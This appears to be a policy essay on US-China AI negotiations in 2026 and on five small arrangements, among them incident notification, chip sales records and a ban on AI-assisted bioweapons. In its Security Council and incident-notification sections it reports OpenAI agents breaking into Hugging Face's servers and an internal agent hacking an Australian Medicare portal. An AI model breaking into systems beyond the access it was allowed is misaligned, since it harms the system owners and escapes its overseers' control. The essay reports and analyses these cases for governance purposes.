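Diplomats call official negotiations "track 1". In "track 2" talks, scientists, former officials and company staff meet without authority to negotiate. "Track 1.5" talks add serving officials, who usually attend in a private capacity. Participants can try out ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. For example, American and Soviet scientists discussed limits on missile defences at the Pugwash conferences years before their governments negotiated any.

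AI developers have taken part in such talks since at least 2023. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva the year before. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. American and Chinese officials knew about the meetings.

Unofficial contacts are difficult when one side asks for something that only a government could comfortably approve. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic had shared the model with selected organisations so they could repair their systems, but none were Chinese.

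Official talks can fail because the wrong people attend. In May 2024 the Biden administration sent technical experts to a meeting on AI in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to send senior officials together with technical experts from their agencies. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom they quote, also wants the talks to include expertise from AI laboratories. Developers' engineers could usefully provide it, as long as they advise the delegation rather than speak for their employers.

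### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the official Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something narrower, a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors".

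The dialogue began on 20 September in New York, alongside trade talks. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. China attended even though three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies twelve days earlier of "distillation", training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda.

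Reports differ on how far the two sides got. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported the next day that they had agreed on an emergency hotline, and named runaway AI agents among the main risks. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) writes only that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

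Huxiu links the hotline to a near miss that CNN revealed on 18 September. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation.

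Neither government has confirmed a connection between the near miss and the dialogue. The near miss cannot explain the dialogue, because the leaders had agreed to it in May and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported the timing in July. The near miss may still have made an incident channel seem more urgent.

### The Security Council on 23 September

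Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington.

Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and later a global alert system. "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone," he said. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Both called for international testing standards, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026).

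Delangue thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

All three had a commercial interest in what they recommended. Roytburg points out that the largest developers could most easily afford the testing and verification that Altman and Amodei wanted, while Hugging Face's business depends on open models. If the Council had heard only from Altman and Amodei, it might have concluded that the industry agreed on what to do.

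The testimony may also have affected bargaining between governments. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. An American negotiator will find it harder to claim that the industry could never accept a slowdown.

The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the executives' proposals needed both governments' support. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

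### What the Washington summit agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the summit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it | The countries agreed to establish it |
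| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. The difference seems harmless while Trump uses the term to mean AI in general, but it could matter if either government later interpreted "SI incidents" narrowly.

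Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. This is consistent with the official texts, since the leaders announced a plan but signed no treaty on AI. The passages on AI in those texts do not define an incident, limit any kind of AI or mention a company. According to Huxiu, the two sides had also not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, and no Chinese agency had clearly taken charge of the channel.

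### Shenzhen and what followed

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next round to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

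Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would be much broader. But Bessent's account comes from an interview, and "involved" could mean very little. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without explaining what they are. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its report is weak evidence of a new commitment.

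Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips unresolved. The US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on overseas data centres three days before they met.

On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the US-China AI dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring companies' duties into the talks for the first time. Neither government appears to have published rules for the incident channel since the Washington summit.

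### Trump's objections and the UN's deadline

Trump has repeatedly spoken against the kind of cooperation his Treasury secretary is negotiating. On the morning of the Washington summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for cooperation despite the summit. In Shenzhen, he opposed global AI regulation while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

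These statements can be reconciled with the channel because Trump objects to rules that might slow American companies, and a promise to warn China about an accident would not slow them. An agreement to share information therefore looks possible under Trump, but he would have to change his mind substantially to accept a limit on training.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the talks modest for a different reason. They think the United States and China trust each other too little for an arms-control deal, so each should describe how it tests and controls its models and then act as it sees fit. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who thinks the talks should aim for some constraints on both countries' AI development.

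Exchanging best practices suits problems that each country already wants to solve, such as keeping terrorists from using AI to make a weapon. It would do little about competitive pressure, because neither country would have a promise that the other will slow down.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious proposal on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to take up the proposal. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first brought all 193 member states together in July, meets again in May 2027. In consultations before the July session, the top priority for governments was help with building their own AI capacity, while for most other groups it was safety.

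### What China wants from the talks

Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three aims for the November dialogue after its writers spoke to people close to the negotiations and participants in track 2 talks:

- The two countries should agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
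- They should settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one fails to report.
- They should place AI in a wider international framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

China therefore wants a more detailed reporting system than any the United States has announced. It also wants equal standing. A channel that let Washington alone decide what counts as a serious threat would look to Chinese officials like another way to supervise Chinese companies.

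Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could begin cooperating before the federal government did. California has signed climate agreements with Chinese ministries, but the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so any cooperation would mainly involve exchanging expertise.

China is also setting up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to share AI and cooperate more closely on innovation.

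Members will probably judge any US-China agreement partly by whether it cuts them off from the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Belfield's plan to withhold advanced chips from countries without certified oversight would face this objection. The United States' rival group, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the summer.

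### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the commitments from the Seoul summit, where Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign. Both sets of companies promised to look for severe dangers by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal security teams. Some of the wording is identical.

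The Chinese commitments ask for more than the Seoul ones on data security and the safety of open-source models. But they do not centre on limits to acceptable risk, as the Seoul ones do, so they are a weaker basis for an agreement on when to stop. Singer suggests that the Chinese government did not want to appear to overregulate an industry it was counting on for growth.

The commitments came from an industry alliance that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides. The alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Because officials help write Chinese pledges, these may be a better sign of coming law than American ones.

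Outsiders have little evidence of how well the companies have kept their promises. The summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave its only two F grades to Zhipu and DeepSeek, but the index depends heavily on what companies publish.

### How far Chinese companies obey

The Chinese government has strong powers over its AI companies. Since August 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Many companies have Communist Party committees. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In 2026 customs officers kept out most of the Nvidia H200 chips that Chinese developers had permission to buy.

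These powers work best on things officials can see, such as a share sale, a public product or a crate of chips. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally, although a limit on training would apply to them.

Chinese companies also have interests of their own. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, officials encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips. That August, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia's chips for the training after persistent technical problems. Other developers have rented advanced chips abroad while their government discouraged purchases at home. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta, prompting a review by China's commerce ministry.

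Chinese local governments have their own reasons to overlook violations by AI companies. Their leaders' careers have long depended partly on growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. Anhui province backs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built much of its development plan around data centres. Local officials can also undermine Beijing's orders when those orders threaten local interests, as some have done with environmental rules. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to improve the readings, and a court later jailed them.

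A strict limit would be especially vulnerable to this kind of evasion. Suppose that ten local governments each have a 95% chance of enforcing a limit on training, independently of one another. The chance that all ten enforce it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Beijing can improve those odds by sending its own inspectors, as it did to enforce pollution rules. Foreign inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspect some Chinese civil nuclear sites, alongside Chinese agencies that are not independent of the Party. An AI agreement could use a similar arrangement, which would require access for foreigners and competent Chinese regulators, but the regulators would not have to be politically independent.

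### How unequal control affects a bargain

The American and Chinese governments differ less in their control over companies than people often assume. Beijing cannot be sure that every company and province will comply, and in June Washington got Anthropic to withdraw its newest models within hours. The larger difference is that an American company can sue its government, lobby Congress and criticise the president in public. Amodei asked the Security Council for international agreements a day after Trump rejected global control of AI. A Chinese chief executive would be very unlikely to do the same.

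China could probably put a limit on AI training into force faster than the United States, because it would not have to wait for Congress or defend the limit in court. It would then have reason to fear that its companies were complying while American companies were still challenging the limit in court. Negotiators could avoid this by having the limit take effect only after both countries had adopted the necessary rules.

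American officials might also treat any violation by a Chinese company as a decision by Beijing. If a provincial government had hidden the training run, the United States could abandon an agreement that China's leaders were trying to keep. The violation would be an example of what Putnam called involuntary defection, an idea people rarely associate with China. The incident channel could let Beijing report such a violation before American intelligence found it, though Beijing would have to admit that it had lost control of a company.

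The opposite danger is that Beijing orders a company to cheat and then helps conceal it. An agreement can reduce that risk by relying less on what companies and their staff tell inspectors and more on counting chips. It would have to hold each government responsible for every developer on its territory, whether it ordered a violation or failed to prevent one. This would be a significant burden for Washington, which would need legal authority over companies that had never agreed to the limit.

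## The smallest arrangements that could work

A joint limit on AI training would need inspectors, chip counts and legal powers that neither the United States nor China has fully put in place. Governments and companies could start several smaller arrangements much sooner. An arrangement is minimal here if it has few parties, gives each few duties, requires little sharing of secret information and needs no new law.

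An arrangement that is small by these measures may not be useful. Two companies can agree more easily than ten, but their agreement may achieve little if the other eight ignore it. Five designs come reasonably close to being both small and useful.

### Telling a foreign government about an accident

Under the first design, a developer whose AI system caused serious harm or escaped its control would tell its own government, which would warn any foreign government affected. Only the governments would sign the agreement. The developer would report what its system did, when, to whom and whether it was still happening, but would not have to reveal the model's weights or training methods.

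Nuclear power offers a precedent. The Soviet Union admitted the April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of such accidents. But radiation sets off detectors in other countries, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a foreign server may leave traces that nobody looks for.

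OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows how slowly such news can spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent hacked into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs.

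At 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed the public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the reported flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). The known harm was small. Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

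Two American state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" within a set time of discovering them. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

Probably neither law would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. California's definition mostly covers events that kill or injure people, or harm from a "catastrophic risk" (a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York largely follows these definitions. An agent that read some files on a statistics server does not seem to fit any of them.

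The table treats both laws as if they had been in force and had covered the breach. It counts from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the breach, and includes one day for the American government to pass on a warning.

| Rule | Report due | Who receives it | When Australia learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | No deadline | Services Australia's public inbox, on 10 September | 11 September, when staff noticed the email |
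| California, 15 days | 27 August | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No set date |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | An office in the state's financial regulator | No set date |
| 72 hours and a cross-border channel | 15 August | The US government | 16 August |

The state laws alone would not have helped Australia, because neither requires officials to warn a foreign government. With a cross-border channel, Australia would have learned 26 days sooner and could have fixed the flaw before somebody else exploited it. A staffed desk at each end would also have avoided the wait in a public inbox.

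Even so, the warning would have come 58 days after the breach, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that period, and it gives companies a slight incentive not to look for breaches. Governments could also require developers to monitor their agents and search the logs regularly, but that would be a much larger duty.

Australia is a close American ally. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, the US government would have had to admit that an American system was responsible, and China might have suspected espionage. A prompt warning could help China tell an accident from an attack, which is a good reason to have the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September. But a government could abuse the channel by blaming real spying on a runaway agent.

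The intermediary government might not pass the warning on, because an AI agent's break-in can reveal a flaw that an intelligence agency would like to use. The United States has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks it favours secrecy. A company might also hide an incident to avoid embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but the victim's records, an employee or an evaluator might reveal it.

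This design is useful only if the companies that run the most capable agents at large scale take part. In the United States these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. A channel with China would also need developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The design works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights usually cannot see how others use it. For those models, the cloud companies that rent out the chips might be better placed to report.

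### Promises that lapse when a rival breaks them

Each developer could publish a promise and say it will drop the promise if a named rival breaks a matching one. It might promise, for example, not to release a new model until outside testers have finished testing it. Anthropic has already taken a similar position on slowing down.

As with a pacing agreement, an evaluator could confirm, without revealing any company's secrets, that each company was still keeping its promises. The companies would not need a new law, but linked promises would carry some antitrust risk, especially if the promises covered the pace of progress.

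A company that cheats gains a lead until its rivals find out. Evaluators might notice, or the company might reveal the cheating by releasing a model too early. The greater danger may be a false alarm, which could make honest companies abandon their promises.

Suppose that five companies take part and that evaluators wrongly accuse each of them in 2% of quarters. Over two years there are 5 × 8 = 40 chances for a mistake, so the probability of at least one false accusation is

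1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

If a second evaluator must confirm each accusation, and independently repeats the mistake one time in ten, the rate falls to 0.2% and the probability to about 8%. The companies could also give the accused time to answer and make the response proportionate, so that one late test report does not end the arrangement.

Unconditional promises, like the independent steps that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend to governments, still bind each party if another withdraws. But a company that fears losing customers by slowing down needs its promise to depend on its competitors slowing down too.

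Every developer that could quickly overtake the others would have to join. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein wants Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to lead a coalition with common testing and reporting rules. That list leaves out Meta and SpaceXAI, either of which might gain by staying outside. Goldstein also wants the coalition to bring in makers of open models. Retaliation would work poorly against a developer that broke its promise by publishing a model's weights, because nobody could undo the release.

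### Sharing chip sales records

In the smallest version of this design, the United States and China would exchange quarterly totals of the AI chips their companies made and sold. Each government would keep the buyers' names to itself. The totals would not limit anyone, but they would give both sides a starting point if they later negotiated a cap.

The American total would require figures from Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies that design their own chips, which could be checked against TSMC's records. The Chinese total would require figures from Huawei and the factories that make its chips. The US government already receives information about licensed exports, but it would rely on companies to report domestic sales voluntarily unless a law or an order under the Defense Production Act required them to.

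A national total may still expose a company's secrets. If Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, the Chinese total is close to Huawei's own output. The United States could infer from a low total that its export controls were working, or tighten them in response to a high one. China might therefore refuse to report a total, or report whichever number suited it.

A cheater would gain little at first, because the records would not restrict its production. It would benefit later if negotiators based a cap on its false figures while it held a hidden stock of chips. The other government could check the figures against suppliers' records, such as those of memory deliveries, but only if it had access to them. Resale and smuggling would also make the records less accurate over time, and a strict limit on training would require records with only tiny errors.

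Chip records apply equally to developers of open and closed models, because both need many chips for training. The records are much less useful for finding out who is running a model with published weights, since a single server can be enough to run it.

### Withholding a dangerous discovery

In late 2026, companies and governments faced a real case of joint restriction. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the US government they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

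The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American government communications, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The agency reportedly also asked them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also describes a request to pause but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The NSA has since disputed these reports and said it is not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

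On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), eight companies backed the government's push: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

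OpenAI and Anthropic described their own restrictions in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December. They had limited access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause, and they justified such research as a way to give defenders time. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as rejecting arguments for restricting American companies' work on cryptography.

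The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had published her objection to a slowdown a day earlier. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports care in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research because people trust cryptography only after experts have repeatedly tried to break it. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in continuing their research.

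The evidence mostly supports her distinction. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so another laboratory could presumably do the same, and a pause by those two would not stop it. The work needs a great deal of compute, which may keep the number of capable groups small for a while. Restricting publication can therefore delay other groups, but perhaps not for long enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer.

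Companies could agree to publish attacks that affect no system in use, and to withhold those that threaten systems people rely on until defenders have had time to replace those systems. Anthropic's earlier conduct suggests that this rule is workable. Its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

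Officials who keep a discovery secret cannot tell defenders what to replace without giving attackers a hint. Soghoian describes how the software developer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. Valsorda inferred that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack a common kind of elliptic-curve cryptography without a quantum computer. Others relayed what they had heard from private sources, and alarming rumours spread. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into a rushed upgrade that causes outages.

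A joint restriction must cover every developer that could make the discovery, including Google and the strongest Chinese laboratories. Everyone can see when a company breaks the agreement by publishing, but continuing the research privately is much harder to detect. Publishing earns a company scientific credit, and a state that continues the research secretly may learn to read other countries' messages. Once an open-weight model is good enough to find the same weakness, withholding the discovery will achieve little.

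This design is also flawed as an agreement between rival states, because the American companies gave their findings to their own government, whose codebreakers could benefit from them. China would have little reason to join an arrangement that let the NSA see the findings first.

### Banning one use

Amodei suggested to the Security Council a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making them by any method, so a new agreement would be useful mainly if it gave AI developers specific duties. They could promise to test whether their models help people make such weapons, block that help and tell their government when a model fails a test. Governments would sign the agreement, and each would be responsible for the developers in its territory.

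This ban would be the easiest for companies to accept because they would lose little revenue. A developer that cheated would mainly save the cost of testing and avoid annoying biologists whose legitimate questions its safeguards would block. A state running a secret weapons programme, as the Soviet Union did after it joined the convention, would have more to gain from cheating.

Outside testers can check a public model by asking it dangerous questions, but they cannot check a model that a government uses in secret. They should not publish detailed results, which might help someone make a weapon. They could instead report only whether a model passed and keep the questions within a small group of cleared experts.

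The ban would also need to cover more than the frontier developers. Goldstein recounts an experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. These weren't biological agents, and designing a molecule is much easier than producing a weapon. But the experiment shows that a model can be dangerous without being a general-purpose frontier model. Companies that make DNA to order would also be useful partners, because they can refuse to supply dangerous sequences.

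Open-weight models are the biggest difficulty, since users can remove a model's safeguards after downloading it. Almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. A ban might be more acceptable if it set conditions for publishing a model's weights instead of forbidding publication. It could require developers, for example, to leave dangerous biology out of the training data and to test the model after trying to remove its safeguards. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral AI would then matter as much to the agreement as OpenAI and Anthropic.

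### Comparing the five

| Design | Who signs | Information that moves | New law | What a cheater gains | How cheating shows | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Two governments; developers promise to report | Facts about one incident | Only for a binding deadline | Less blame, or a flaw to exploit | Victim's records, staff, evaluators | Late discovery, narrow definitions |
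| Matching promises | Each developer separately | An evaluator's yes or no | None, but some antitrust risk | A lead until rivals notice | Evaluators, early releases | False alarms, developers that stay out |
| Chip sales records | Two governments, with figures from chip firms | Production and sales totals | Perhaps, for domestic sales | A hidden stock of chips | Suppliers' records that do not match | Smuggling, distrust of the figures |
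| Restricted findings | Developers and a government | The finding, to that government | None | Scientific credit, or an intelligence advantage | Publication, but rarely private research | Rediscovery, leaks |
| Ban on one use | Governments; developers promise to test | Whether a model passed | Only for binding duties | Little for a company, more for a state | Tests of public models | Open weights, secret state programmes |

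Incident notification seems the easiest arrangement for rival states to start, because it needs only two governments at first and does not slow either side's AI development. Matching promises require less from governments but more from companies, since one important developer can undermine the arrangement by staying out. Chip records would be the most useful preparation for a limit on training, but they require more trust than their modest purpose suggests, because each government would worry about how the other might use the totals.

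### Whether small arrangements grow

Supporters of small steps expect them to build the trust and procedures that larger agreements need. MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States and China might eventually discuss red lines and limits on releases, but only after gradual confidence-building. The Cold War offers some support for this approach. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. That August, with Britain, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the crisis may explain both agreements, so their order doesn't show that the hotline led to the treaty.

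OpenAI and Anthropic have followed a similar path. In the summer of 2025 each tested the safety of the other's public models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). By December 2026 they were coordinating what to disclose about discoveries made by unreleased models. The earlier testing may have made that easier, but the government had also given them a strong reason to cooperate.

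The opposing worry is that a small agreement satisfies the public and lets politicians move on. The 1963 test ban, for example, ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed voters, but the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more tests underground than they had conducted before the treaty. Governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Similarly, states accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections in 1972 and have never managed to add them.

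The test ban removed the harm people could see, but the Montreal Protocol kept attention on the ozone layer by requiring governments to review its limits at least every four years from 1990, while its scientific panels kept reporting to them how much damage remained. Small arrangements may therefore be more likely to grow if they produce regular evidence about the larger problem.

By that standard, incident notification has an advantage, as long as governments publish at least a summary of the reports. According to Information Age, the Medicare breach led Australia to set up a taskforce and strengthened its government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. If OpenAI had warned officials confidentially and they had quietly fixed the flaw, that pressure for legislation might never have developed. Joint restriction could prevent such pressure more directly, because its purpose is to keep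 a danger out of public view.

A ban on biological weapons could use up political will, as the test ban did. It would address the danger that is easiest to explain to voters and leave the pace of AI development untouched. Negotiators could reduce that risk by writing a fixed review date into the ban and starting work on chip records at the same time.
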